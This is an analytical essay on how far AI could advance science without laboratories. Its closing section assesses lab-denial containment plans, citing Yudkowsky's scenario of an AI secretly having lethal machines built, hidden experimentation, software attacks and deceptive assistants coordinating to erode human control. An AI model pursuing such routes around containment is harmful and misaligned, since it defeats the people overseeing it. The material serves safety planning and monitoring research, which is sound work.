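Zahavy argues in *LLMs Can't Jump* (2026) that language models lack one of the three kinds of reasoning that science needs. They can work out what follows from given assumptions (deduction) and find rules in repeated examples (induction), but in Zahavy's view they cannot propose a completely new explanation for a puzzling fact (abduction). The main example is Einstein's principle of equivalence. Newton's theory faced no decisive crisis when Einstein began, so Zahavy thinks that summarising the data could not have produced the principle. Einstein reached it by imagining what a person in a falling lift would feel, and a system that has only read text has no experience of falling. Zahavy suggests training AI in realistic simulated worlds where it can act.

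Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, describe two replies. Zheng-Xin points out that Richard Feynman later reached Einstein's equations largely by deduction from special relativity and quantum theory. But nobody could have done this in 1915, because the quantum theory he used did not exist. Farmer replies that some abduction can happen on paper because it only involves recognising that two things are the same, such as the mass that resists a push and the mass that gravity pulls on.

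Balani and Panda add the case of Max Planck, who in 1900 proposed that matter exchanges energy with radiation only in fixed amounts:

E = hν

where ν is the frequency of the radiation and h is a new constant. Planck did not need to imagine any bodily experience, so this is a good objection to Zahavy. Their own explanation is less convincing. They argue that Planck had no data set to summarise and acted because the old theory predicted infinite energy, and that a machine will make such a leap only if its errors have a physical cost. In fact Planck had just received new measurements from Heinrich Rubens in Berlin. He found a formula that fitted them in October 1900, and then spent about two months looking for an explanation, which led him to the fixed amounts. Shalyt and colleagues accordingly class Planck's early formula with laws that people fitted to data before they understood them. Nor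 is it clear why a mistake has to cost a machine anything physical, since a program searching for a proof can give up on an idea when Lean rejects it.

Shalyt and colleagues sort discoveries in physics into three groups: new solutions and devices, new equations and laws, and new mathematical frameworks or principles. AI has produced examples of the first two, including AlphaFold's protein shapes and new formulas for particle collisions. They put a question mark beside the third group, which includes calculus and general relativity. They think AI lacks the skill of choosing the right question or principle, and they worry that researchers are moving further away from it by building systems that predict well without explaining anything.

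The 2026 proofs weaken this argument without refuting it. Many people had thought that the Riemann hypothesis would need a deep new insight. According to Zador, in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the mathematician Terence Tao said in March that such a problem would probably require either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between existing areas. In October Tao thought AI still could not touch it, and suggested that people and AI together might make further progress around 2050. So far as mathematicians can tell, the proof did not need a new type of mathematics, but it did combine an unusual number of existing ones. Zador compared it with four other proofs written in Lean and found that it drew on the most fields, 12, and had the highest share of links between fields, 29%. (The comparison is rough. A program assigned files to fields largely by their names, and an enormous proof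 has more opportunities to wander.)

An AI system may solve a problem without inventing a new principle, even if experts believed the problem required one. Nobody knows how many open questions in physics or chemistry could be solved this way.

AI systems have also shown signs of real invention. In *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson 2026), the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had spent much of her career on the Unique Games Conjecture, describes OpenAI's proof as using "a completely new bizarre code". It was unlike the codes that researchers in the field normally use, and she suspected that a more natural proof existed. The code is evidence that AI can do more than rearrange what people have written, although it served to answer a question that somebody else had asked. Zhang likewise says that in AI discoveries generally, people supplied both the problem and the standard for judging a solution.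 Claude's by-product in August is a small exception, since nobody had asked for that result.

Once Einstein had written down his requirements, such as agreement with Newton and the conservation of energy, finding the equations was a mathematical problem with very few possible answers. The systems that proved the 2026 theorems could plausibly solve a problem like that. It is less clear that they could have chosen the requirements, since Einstein's final theory did not satisfy some of the ones he favoured.

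*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's reaction to the proof, which was that the methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". He may well be right, but physical principles are often hard to test definitively. A computer checked the 17 million lines of proof in less than a day. Einstein, however, kept his *Entwurf* theory for more than two years. It explained less than half of the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, but that was not enough to refute it.

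## What share of progress could a system without a laboratory make?

AI systems can now make a large share of the progress in mathematics without a laboratory. How large their share could be in chemistry or medicine depends partly on which of three quantities people mean by "share".

Reasoning's share of scientific progress depends on how we measure it. Suppose a group of battery chemists made 20 discoveries in the past ten years, two of which needed no new experiment. Measured by past discoveries, reasoning's share is 10%. If the chemists spent 60% of their working hours reading, planning, calculating and writing, its share measured by time is 60%. If they lost their laboratory today and could still make five discoveries in the next ten years from existing data, instead of the 20 they would otherwise have made, its share measured by what they could do without experiments is 25%.

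### Discoveries, hours and what is left in the data

Krauss's counts of major discoveries are closest to the 10%, and they describe how people worked, not what else might have been possible.

There are only rough estimates of how much of scientists' working time goes to tasks that can be done by reasoning alone. In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, the research institute Epoch AI reviewed 14 tasks listed for medical scientists in an occupational survey. It judged that six of them, such as writing papers and grant applications, need only abstract reasoning. Just one of those six was among the five most important tasks. This is a count of tasks, not hours, and some of the judgements are debatable. For example, Epoch AI put "plan and direct studies" among the tasks that need more than reasoning, but a system could do the planning without any physical action.

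Spending is another rough guide. Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) puts labour at about two-thirds of the cost of research and development. But wages also pay for manual work, such as feeding mice and cleaning glassware, so thinking probably accounts for a smaller share.

The battery chemists' 25% is the figure that matters for a system with no laboratory, and nobody has measured it for any real field. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that it would be low for most practical skills. Reed imagines a data centre of brilliant AIs cut off from the world. Learning more from each example would not help them with a task that has no examples. Simulated examples would not help much either, because the AIs could not tell whether a higher score in the simulation meant they were better at the real task. Reed is writing mainly about work such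 as negotiating or designing military drones. Scientists have recorded far more of what they do, so a system would rarely start from nothing in science, but it would still lack the result of any drug combination that nobody has tried.

A system without a laboratory can also run out of discoveries to make from existing data. A fast system might make all five of the chemists' remaining discoveries in a week, and then none for the rest of the ten years. A cleverer system might make eight, but it would eventually run out too.

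### Amdahl's law

Even with a laboratory, faster thinking speeds up only part of the work. In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl described the same limit for computer programs. If p is the part of the work that gets faster and s is how many times faster it gets, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a research project takes ten months, with seven months of thinking and three of experiments, so that p is 0.7.

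| Speed of thinking | Months of thinking | Months of experiments | Overall speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| 10 times faster | 0.7 | 3 | 2.7 |
| 100 times faster | 0.07 | 3 | 3.3 |
| Infinitely fast | 0 | 3 | 3.3 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first tenfold improvement. After that, the project consists almost entirely of waiting for experiments.

In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, Duraisamy uses the law to compare fields. If AI can speed up 90% of the work in pure mathematics, the overall speedup is at most a factor of ten. If it can speed up 30% of the work in commercial aviation, the limit is about 1.4. Both percentages are guesses, and Duraisamy warns that they could change.

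*Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026) points out that the original law assumes a fixed division between the part of the work that can be sped up and the part that can't. In mathematics, that division has already shifted. Human referees used to take a long time to check a long proof, so a forecaster might have put checking in the part that AI couldn't speed up. Computers can now automatically check proofs written in a language such as Lean, as they did for the 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

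The factor of 3.3 applies only to a system with laboratory access, because Amdahl's law also assumes that somebody does the experiments. Without a laboratory, the three months of experiments are never done, so the speedup is zero for any project that needs even one new experiment, however fast the thinking.

### What if better thinking halves the experiments?

Now suppose that the same project has a much better planner, who can get the answer from half as many experiments. The experiments take 1.5 months instead of three. With infinitely fast thinking, the project is

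10 / 1.5 ≈ 6.7

times as fast as it was originally, twice the limit in the table. To make it ten times as fast, the planner would have to cut the experiments by two-thirds, to one month.

The original team may have had little reason to look for these savings. At human speed, halving the experiments would have shortened the project only from 10 months to 8.5. If finding the better plan had taken ten times as much thinking, the team would have spent 70 months thinking to save six weeks of experiments. A system that thinks 100 times faster could do that thinking in about three weeks and finish the whole project in 2.2 months. The number of experiments people run today is therefore a poor guide to how many are necessary, because for people a test is often quicker than the thinking needed to avoid it.

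Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who both warn that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, make a similar argument. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, accept that even a civilisation of very fast thinkers would sometimes have to wait for results. But they think people overestimate the waiting, and they list ways to reduce it:

- finding the answer in data that already exist;
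- thinking of a quicker test that is just as reliable;
- running many rough tests at once instead of one careful test;
- changing many things in one experiment and untangling the results afterwards;
- building equipment that does experiments faster, such as a single bacterium that makes every drug a researcher wants to try;
- making something that works whichever of the ten best guesses is true.

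Their comparison of software with space probes supports the general point. Programmers constantly try things that don't quite work, because trying takes little time or effort. Engineers can't do that with a probe, so they think much harder before the launch and fit instruments that can collect data for questions nobody has asked yet.

Most of the list is no use to a system without a laboratory, though, because only finding the answer in old data requires no physical work. Making something that covers ten guesses avoids the test, but somebody still has to make it. It is also practical only when there are few uncertainties, since twenty independent yes-or-no questions have more than a million possible sets of answers.

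In 1977 engineers launched a GPS test satellite with a correction for relativity that they could switch on from the ground. They ran its clock without the correction for about 20 days, found that Einstein's prediction was right to within about 1%, and then switched the correction on. This relied more on measurement than the arrangement Yudkowsky and Soares describe, in which GPS satellites carried one clock that allowed for Einstein's theory and one that didn't.

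Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that the world lost nothing by waiting eight years for the 1919 eclipse to test general relativity, because Mercury's orbit had already shown that the theory was right. Mercury was strong evidence for the finished theory. But the eight years start in 1911, and in 1914 Einstein was still predicting about half the correct bending of starlight. If war had not stopped astronomers from photographing an eclipse that year, their photographs might have shown him that something was wrong a year before he worked it out.

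Studies of self-driving laboratories give some direct evidence of how many experiments good planning can save. These laboratories use machine learning to choose each experiment and robots to carry it out. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed studies that compared this way of choosing experiments with a simpler one, such as picking them at random. In the median study, machine learning needed about one-sixth as many experiments to reach the same goal. A similar cut, from three months of experiments to two weeks, would raise the limit in the worked example from 3.3 to 20.

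A good chemist doesn't pick experiments at random, so the saving over current practice is probably smaller. The planning program also needs results to learn from. Adesiji and colleagues found that its advantage, measured by the best result found, peaked after 10 to 20 experiments per variable, or 50 to 100 experiments for five variables.

### Amodei's forecast includes laboratories

In 2024 Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, predicted that powerful AI could produce 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years. Amodei runs Anthropic, which would benefit if people believed this, but his essay also has one of the clearest accounts of what more intelligence can't do. He compares intelligence to the pilots in an air force. Hiring more of them doesn't help much if there are no more planes. He lists five things that can run short or get in the way:

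- **Speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- **Data.** Particle physicists already have plenty of theories, but too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** Nobody can predict a chaotic system very far ahead.
- **Human constraints.** Laws, habits and institutions slow things down, sometimes for good reasons.
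- **Physical laws.** Nothing can travel faster than light, for instance.

Amodei expects AI to loosen some of these limits over time, for example by inventing a test on cells that replaces a test on animals.

Amodei's forecast of a tenfold speedup assumes that the AI controls laboratory robots or tells people which experiments to run, as a senior scientist does with graduate students. The forecast is often quoted without this assumption, and Amodei says the most common misconception about his view is that he is talking about AI "as merely a tool to analyze data". He gives no figure for a system without laboratory access.

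Amodei bases the tenfold figure mainly on the idea that more than half of the progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique. He thinks cleverer scientists could make such discoveries much more often. One of his examples is CRISPR, a method of editing genes that comes from a defence system in bacteria. Biologists had known about part of this system since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

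The history of CRISPR partly supports the case for reasoning without a laboratory. In 2005 Francisco Mojica and others compared published DNA sequences and noticed that pieces of bacterial DNA matched virus DNA, which suggested that bacteria were using the pieces to recognise invaders. A reasoning system could have made the comparison earlier, although not in the 1980s, when few virus sequences were available. But the editing method also depends on a small RNA molecule whose role Emmanuelle Charpentier's team reported only in 2011, after experiments on bacteria. Better reasoning could have saved some of the 25 years it took to develop the method, but probably not most of them without new experiments.

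Amodei doubts that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in a single year, even with laboratories, because researchers would have to get too many things right the first time, including animal experiments and the design of new microscopes. He is more optimistic about clinical trials, which he thinks are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. The number of patients needed to detect a benefit falls with the square of the benefit's size, so a drug that works twice as well would still need a trial, but with about a quarter as many patients.

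### More ideas than anyone can test

Google DeepMind's researchers think the shortage of validation is getting worse in most fields. AI makes hypotheses easy to produce, but scientists already struggle to get enough time in the facilities needed to test them. Automated laboratories may help, but they are expensive and suit only some kinds of work. The company has opened its own laboratory at the Francis Crick Institute in London, so it evidently doesn't expect computers alone to be enough.

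A larger supply of ideas may add very little by itself. Suppose a laboratory can test 100 ideas a year and 5% of them turn out to be right, so it makes five discoveries. If an AI supplies a million ideas of the same quality, the laboratory still makes five. If the AI instead ranks the ideas well enough that 20% of the tested ones are right, the laboratory makes 20. The most it could make in a year is 100, one for each test.

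Ranking is where recent progress in protein design has been so valuable, since about 20 tests can now often do the work of thousands.

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, model scientific productivity as the product of four numbers, one each for choosing questions, having ideas, designing candidates and testing them. Doubling the quality of the designs doubles the output even if the laboratory doesn't change, so the model predicts larger gains than Amdahl's law does. But the output is zero if the number for testing is zero.

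The supply of tests could also grow. Tomašev and colleagues describe laboratories that let a program order experiments as it would call an online service. They also expect AI to find suitable patients for clinical trials faster by searching medical records.

### Weak links

Economists have a more general version of Amdahl's law, in which production is a chain of tasks and the weakest link limits the result. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) gives the example of inverting a matrix, a standard operation on a table of numbers. A computer does it almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

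Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, work out what happens if machines become infinitely good at some tasks and everything else stays the same. If those tasks used to account for a share s of the cost, total output rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

where σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is close to zero, the tasks are like the ingredients of a strict recipe, and extra flour can't replace missing eggs. If thinking makes up 70% of the cost of research and becomes infinitely good, the limit depends enormously on σ.

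| σ | Maximum speedup |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 3.3 |
| 0.75 | 37 |
| 1 | No limit |

When σ is 0.5, the formula is the same as Amdahl's limit. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 for the whole economy. At that value, doing a third of all work infinitely well would raise output by less than a fifth. They also estimate that American business would have lost 87% of its productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 if machines had improved at the same rate but taken over no new tasks. That figure depends partly on ChatGPT's estimates of how quickly tasks were automated. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes most of the gap between economists' modest forecasts and those of AI companies to disagreement about weak links.

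Benjamin Jones applies similar reasoning to research and gets much higher limits, because he assumes that research teams can move money between tasks. With σ at 0.5, the limit is Amdahl's limit squared. If thinking became free, researchers would save the time it takes and could spend the money on more experiments. If AI and other machines became infinitely good at everything except 75% of the tasks that people now do, research would go four times as fast. If people were left with only 10% of their current tasks, it would go 225 times as fast. Jones expects enormous gains in pure mathematics and possibly modest ones in drug development and particle physics, where experiments are a large part of the work. More money also can't shorten some steps, such as waiting for laboratory mice to mature.

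Nobody knows the right value of σ for research. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers machine learning, where experiments consist of training and testing models on scarce computer chips. Estimates from other industries imply that unlimited intelligence would speed up AI research by a factor of between 2 and about 100 with the same supply of chips. The essay argues that the speedup would be in the upper part of that range or beyond it, because researchers can run more experiments on the same chips as programs become more efficient, and small experiments can often stand in for large ones. The number of experiments close in size to the largest training runs has fallen over the past decade, but progress has not slowed.

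A reader of the essay pointed out that these limits depend heavily on the starting point. If one slow researcher did all the world's work on AI, the same formula, with a typical σ, would imply that billions of geniuses could go only about four times as fast as that researcher. Real AI companies, with far fewer people, already go much more than four times as fast. The formula may work for small changes and fail badly for large ones.

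The formula also fails for a system with no laboratory. Whenever σ is less than 1, removing any essential task reduces output to zero, so the formula implies that a field that uses experiments would make no progress without them. But some advances in chemistry need no new experiment, and others can be reached by more than one route. The weak-links model is a better guide to a single drug, which has to pass every stage, than to a whole field, where a system can choose problems it can finish.

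### Working out a technology before anyone can build it

These models treat progress as a single quantity, but some technologies are much harder to develop than others. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) proposes studying technologies one at a time. A researcher would define a technology, such as a space probe that copies itself, state how capable the AIs are and what equipment they control, and estimate how long they would need to develop it. Epoch AI knows of only one public study that does this, on how fast robots could build solar power.

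People have sometimes worked out a good deal about a technology in advance. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that rockets could reach space, 41 years before one did. His equation links a rocket's final speed v to the speed of its exhaust u:

starting mass / final mass = e^(v/u)

Reaching orbit takes about 8 kilometres per second, before counting losses to gravity and air resistance. The exhaust from burning hydrogen and oxygen leaves at about 4 kilometres per second, so the rocket must weigh e² ≈ 7 times as much at the start as at the end. Gunpowder's exhaust leaves at about 1 kilometre per second, so the rocket would have to weigh e⁸ ≈ 3,000 times as much. Tsiolkovsky could therefore rule out gunpowder and recommend liquid fuels without building anything.

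Engineers couldn't learn from the equation how to pump liquid oxygen into a fire or keep the engine from melting. They spent much of the next 41 years finding out, and many of their rockets exploded. Epoch AI also admits that it picked its examples because they came true. The examples show that a reasoning system could sometimes identify, decades early, a feasible technology and the best way to approach it, which is valuable but far short of a working machine.

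### Estimates by field

The table below gives estimates of how much progress a reasoning system could make in ten years without new observations or physical experiments, as a share of the important advances that people and AI would make in that time with normal laboratories. The estimates are judgements based on the cases and arguments above, not measurements. They assume that the system matches the best human experts in every field, thinks much faster, and has the published record and a great deal of computing power, but receives no new data from anyone during the ten years.

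"Could propose" means the right answer, or a working design, would be among the system's few best suggestions. "Could establish" means the system could also show that the suggestion was right, by the field's usual standards. The gap between the two is large in every field except mathematics and machine learning. In chemistry, for example, a system could produce many good candidates but often couldn't tell which were good.

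Machine learning needs no physical laboratory for most of its experiments, so it comes close to mathematics. Epoch AI has begun to study it in more detail by listing more than sixty AI research tasks and rating how far AI can already do each. Medicine is at the other extreme. A system without a laboratory could occasionally settle a question about an existing drug by reanalysing old trials and health records, but it could not show that a new drug works. Even with laboratories, progress takes years to reach patients. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, published in 2025, points out that any drug approved by 2030 would already have been in development then.

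Well-informed people could reasonably halve or double most of the figures for the laboratory sciences, but the order of the fields is more reliable.

| Field | Could propose | Could establish | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 95–100% | 95–100% | Computers can check proofs, and very little of the subject depends on new data. |
| Machine learning | 80–95% | 70–90% | Most experiments run on computers. Chips are limited, and robots and some products need new data from the world. |
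| Theoretical physics | 60–85% | 30–50% | A system can derive the consequences of well-tested theories, but new laws need new observations. |
| Chemistry | 30–60% | 5–15% | Calculations work well for small molecules and orderly crystals. They are much less reliable for catalysts, disordered materials and ways of making things. |
| Biology | 15–40% | 3–10% | Published data contain unused connections, and protein shapes are often predictable. The behaviour of whole cells mostly isn't. |
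| Medicine | 10–30% | 1–5% | Old data can suggest new uses for drugs, but most drugs fail in people for reasons nobody predicted. |
| Engineering, apart from software | 30–60% | 10–20% | Familiar designs with large safety margins can work the first time. High-performance machines and new materials usually need testing. |

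## What follows for safety plans that keep an AI away from laboratories?

If a system without a laboratory could establish only about a tenth of the important advances in chemistry, keeping a dangerous AI away from laboratories looks like a sensible precaution. How much it protects people depends on four containment assumptions, which are easy to run together:

1. Without a laboratory, an AI cannot learn anything new about the physical world.
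2. Without a laboratory, an AI cannot get a new physical technology to work.
3. An AI without a laboratory therefore cannot do serious harm.
4. People can in practice keep an AI away from laboratories.

All but the last are about what an AI could do without a laboratory, so they offer no protection if the AI turns out to have one.

### Learning without a laboratory

An AI without a laboratory can still learn new things. Le Verrier worked out where Neptune was from other people's measurements, and theorists calculated that certain hydrogen compounds would superconduct before anyone had tested them.

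An AI without a laboratory usually has no way to find out which of its ideas are right. This protects people less than it might seem to, because a short list of good guesses is valuable to anyone who has a laboratory. A chemist who receives 20 candidates, one of which probably works, may need only a few weeks of testing instead of several years.

The assumption also fits almost no existing system. The ten-year estimates above are for an AI that receives no new data from anyone. Scientists paste new measurements into commercial models all day and ask what they mean, and many models can search the web for papers published that day. A developer could keep such a model away from every laboratory and it would still see many results, though it wouldn't get to choose the experiments.

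### Would an untested technology work?

Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence would need very little experiment. In one of his scenarios, it designs a new kind of microscopic machine on a computer, and people produce the first ones without knowing what they are making. The technology soon works well enough to kill everybody. He calls this scenario a lower bound, meaning that a much cleverer mind would presumably think of something better.

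titotal, the physicist who criticised Yudkowsky's claim about the falling apple, replies that nobody could compute the necessary predictions without trials. Even the best methods miss the band gaps of some ordinary crystals by several per cent, and a working machine in an uncontrolled environment is much harder to predict than a crystal. The scenario also has several stages, each of which relies on the one before, so the errors build up. titotal put the chance that at least one stage is beyond any practical calculation at more than 99%.

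An AI can't get some of the missing information by thinking. titotal imagines an AI that has chatted with an employee for a week and must guess the employee's password on the first try. Suppose it learns that the password is the name of the employee's first cat, which a stranger named 20 years ago. Hardly anything in the chat would help it guess the name.

One reader replied that the AI could ignore the password and look for a flaw in the software that checks it. Showing that one plan is impossible does not rule out the others. titotal answered that this reply could defend any claim, including the claim that a newly built AI with no access to anything could kill everyone within a minute. Both are right, but their points apply to different questions. Anyone estimating how likely a catastrophe is should want a reason to believe that a workable plan exists, but when deciding whether to rely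 on a restriction, they should worry about plans that nobody has thought of.

Other readers brought up AlphaFold. Yudkowsky recalls critics who doubted that even a superintelligence could predict the shapes of proteins, and AlphaFold then learned to do it. titotal agreed that machine learning might solve other problems too, but saw no reason to expect it to solve every hard one. AlphaFold also learned from a huge archive of measured protein structures, and there is no such archive for a machine that doesn't exist yet.

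A better reply is that a designer can choose which problem to solve. An AI needs only one machine that it can predict, even if most possible machines are unpredictable. That machine would probably be simple and similar to something people have already tested, like the oversized designs that engineers trust without a prototype. It would be less impressive than the technology in Yudkowsky's scenario, but it could still be harmful.

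titotal also set a high standard, since the plan had to kill practically everyone within the first few attempts. A reckless AI might settle for worse odds. If an untested design has a 5% chance of working, the chance that at least one of ten independent designs works is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

So "it probably won't work the first time" is weak protection against anyone who gets ten tries.

The two views are closer than they look, because the AI in Yudkowsky's scenario has access to laboratories through the people who make its first machines. The disagreement is about whether the AI would need a couple of rounds of trials or a great many. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, Yudkowsky and Soares point to the Human Genome Project, which scientists expected to take 15 years and $3 billion. The scientists finished two years early and $300 million under budget,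 and did most of the mapping in the last two years with better methods and equipment. This shows that clever people can speed up experiments a lot, but they still needed 13 years, and laboratories in which to improve the equipment.

The record of human engineers supports titotal's view. Chips are among the easiest complicated machines to simulate, yet in Siemens' surveys only about 14% of respondents working on chips in 2024, and 5% in 2026, said their first version was good enough to put into production. A superintelligence would do better, but nobody knows by how much, so this record can't settle the dispute. It does make it likely that a complicated machine of a completely new type would need many trials.

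If so, an AI that wanted to build one would find it harder to stay hidden. titotal points out that it might need premises, staff and a cover story, that the work could take far longer than the days or weeks a fully computed plan would take, and that every failed trial might give it away. On this view, watching for unexplained experiments could be one of the most useful things a safety team can do.

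### Harm that needs no laboratory

An AI that could never get a new physical technology to work could still do serious harm, because a lot of harm needs no laboratory. In May 2017, malicious software called WannaCry locked computers in about 150 countries, and hospitals in England had to cancel thousands of appointments. An attacker can test an attack on a copy of the target software, so checking that it works may take only seconds.

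AI models were already getting better at such work in 2025. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models for dangerous abilities. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, that year it tested the first model able to complete computer security tasks that usually require more than ten years of experience. The length of tasks models could finish without help was doubling about every eight months.

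A whole attack is harder than a single task. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a trial that gave AI tools to half the participants. Nearly everyone failed to complete the more difficult attacks, with or without AI, and most differences between the groups were too small to distinguish from chance. But the trial used models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which have since been replaced by much stronger ones. It also measured how much AI helps a person, which may be very different from what an AI agent can do alone.

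Some dangerous technology would be pure mathematics. Much of the security of online banking and private messages depends on problems that no known method can solve quickly on an ordinary computer, such as finding the factors of a very large number. A quick method may not exist, but if one does, a system with only a computer could find it and check that it works.

People might lose control of events even if AI invents nothing. One reader of titotal's essay imagined everybody relying on AI assistants as capable as the best human experts. If the assistants were deceptive and able to coordinate, people could lose control gradually.

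### Who is connecting AI to laboratories?

In 2026, companies and governments were giving AI much of the access that a plan of this kind would deny. Ginkgo Bioworks lets scientists anywhere submit an experiment, see the price and have the company's laboratory run it. OpenAI connected one of its models to Ginkgo's robots, and the model designed experiments, received the results and designed the next ones. Over more than 36,000 reactions, the system made a standard laboratory process 40% cheaper than a published benchmark. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* describes the collaboration.

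In August 2026 Anthropic introduced the Model Hardware Standard, a common language that lets AI agents operate instruments and robot arms. Specialists normally need weeks or months to connect a laboratory's equipment, and Anthropic reports that the standard cuts this to hours or minutes. It works with any company's models and any device that has a programming interface, and Anthropic intends to make it open source. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University used it to run one type of experiment about three times as fast as before. At QuEra, which builds quantum computers, an AI agent developed a controller that automatically returns a laser to its exact frequency 99.3% of the time.

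AI agents still make mistakes that a technician wouldn't. When foam in some samples caused errors at the drug company Genentech, researchers had to guide Claude to see that the problem was physical and not a software bug.

The standard also lets a machine's owner record safety limits, such as how fast a robot arm may move. The Next Web's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude* notes that the EU's Machinery Regulation will apply to AI-based safety functions from 20 January 2027. But a speed limit only stops a robot arm from hitting somebody, and doesn't reveal what an experiment is for.

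AI companies are also building their own laboratories. Google DeepMind has one in London. Anthropic has opened some for basic research, according to SynBioBeta's *Anthropic Is Hiring Biologists, Building Wet Labs, and Betting Big* (2026). In April, Anthropic also paid roughly $400 million in stock for Coefficient Bio, an eight-person start-up that was building AI tools for planning drug development. R&D World reports that Anthropic will run its own drug discovery programme for neglected diseases.

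Governments are paying for more automated laboratories. The US government's Genesis Mission will connect AI models with automated facilities and data at the national laboratories. Scientific American reports that the energy secretary opened a $47 million Ginkgo system at one of them in December 2025. The US National Science Foundation has put $100 million into a national network of automated laboratories. Google DeepMind wants governments to build central facilities that many scientists can share.

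A developer can still withhold laboratory access from one system, such as a model it is testing before release. Withholding access from a model that millions of people use would be much harder. A government that tried would also give up the medicines and materials that it is funding these laboratories to find.

### When people follow an AI's advice

An AI with no connection to laboratory equipment can still have experiments done if people follow its advice. Gary Peltz's group, for example, tested drugs that Co-Scientist suggested, and Google DeepMind now funds independent scientists to test ideas they develop with its AI.

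How much this achieves depends partly on the laboratory skill of the people working with the AI. Laboratory work requires tacit knowledge, which an AI may be unable to teach a beginner in writing. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is the largest public trial of this question. It randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups: 77 had AI models and the internet, and 76 had only the internet. The participants worked on laboratory tasks for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. They received training only in safety and, before being assigned to groups, in using AI. The models had their safety filters switched off.

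Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) without it. Specialists and experienced forecasters had expected 27% and 12%. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, which fits the idea that people learn manual skills better by watching than by reading.

With only nine successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial of this size would have detected it only about 36% of the time. The people with AI tended to get further through the steps. Hong and colleagues pooled the results for all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, which ran the trial, concludes with some confidence that there was no large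 effect.

The result is weaker evidence about tacit knowledge than it first seemed. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models and found that the models had often given wrong advice, even about a step that people could do entirely on a computer. Models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so a new trial might find a larger benefit.

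AISI has more worrying results. People without a scientific background who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for a difficult experiment, compared with people who had only the internet. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that in AISI's internal studies, novices with AI could also succeed at hard laboratory tasks, not only at planning.

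None of these results shows what an AI could achieve through experts. A skilled laboratory already has the tacit knowledge, so it can do more with good ideas than a beginner can. METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, wants researchers to start planning trials with expert teams now, because these trials will be harder to run. Experts are harder to recruit than novices, and success is harder to define when the work is new.

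### What buys time, and what to measure

Of the four assumptions, the one about getting a new physical technology to work provides the most time. The amount depends on the number of experiments and the speed of the laboratory. Suppose a technology needs 20 rounds of experiments, each of which takes two weeks and depends on the one before. Even a system that thinks instantly would need 40 weeks, or about 13 if automation made the experiments three times as fast. The A-Lab goes through its cycle roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher, which would cut 40 weeks to about three days, but many experiments can't be sped up like this.

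Withholding laboratory access can also give a developer more time, but mainly if it hasn't released the model. An AI without a laboratory can still learn new things and do serious harm. Keeping it away from laboratories therefore delays only one kind of danger, and the developer needs separate protection against attacks through software.

The delay will shrink if models come to need fewer experiments, so developers should measure how many each model needs. They could give every new model the same harmless design problems, have a laboratory build and test its designs, and count the rounds of testing until one works. They should also record how often the first design works. If the usual number of rounds fell from 20 to five, the delay would fall by three-quarters.

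A cheaper measure is how well a model chooses the next experiment. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) took 20 real decisions from laboratory records, gave AI agents what the scientists had known at the time and asked them what to do next. The best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria. These scores offer limited reassurance because they could rise quickly. The agents usually understood the earlier experiments, and one-sentence hints showed that they often had the knowledge they needed. The scores also depend on what one laboratory decided, which may not have been the only good choice. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces another test, with 100 routine tasks in which an agent must interpret raw laboratory data.

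Tests on a computer can't show whether people will get an experiment to work. METR recommends a new trial with people about every six months, because models now beat experts on most biology tests and four leading models came out during the trial with 153 novices. That trial cost $1.9 million, which is very little for a large AI company. METR also advises companies to have safeguards ready before a trial shows they need them.

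Finally, developers should keep track of the access their models already have, for example by recording which instruments each model can operate and which experiments people run on its advice. To test whether staff check a model's requests, a developer could add a few harmless but unexplained experiments to them and count how many the staff question.
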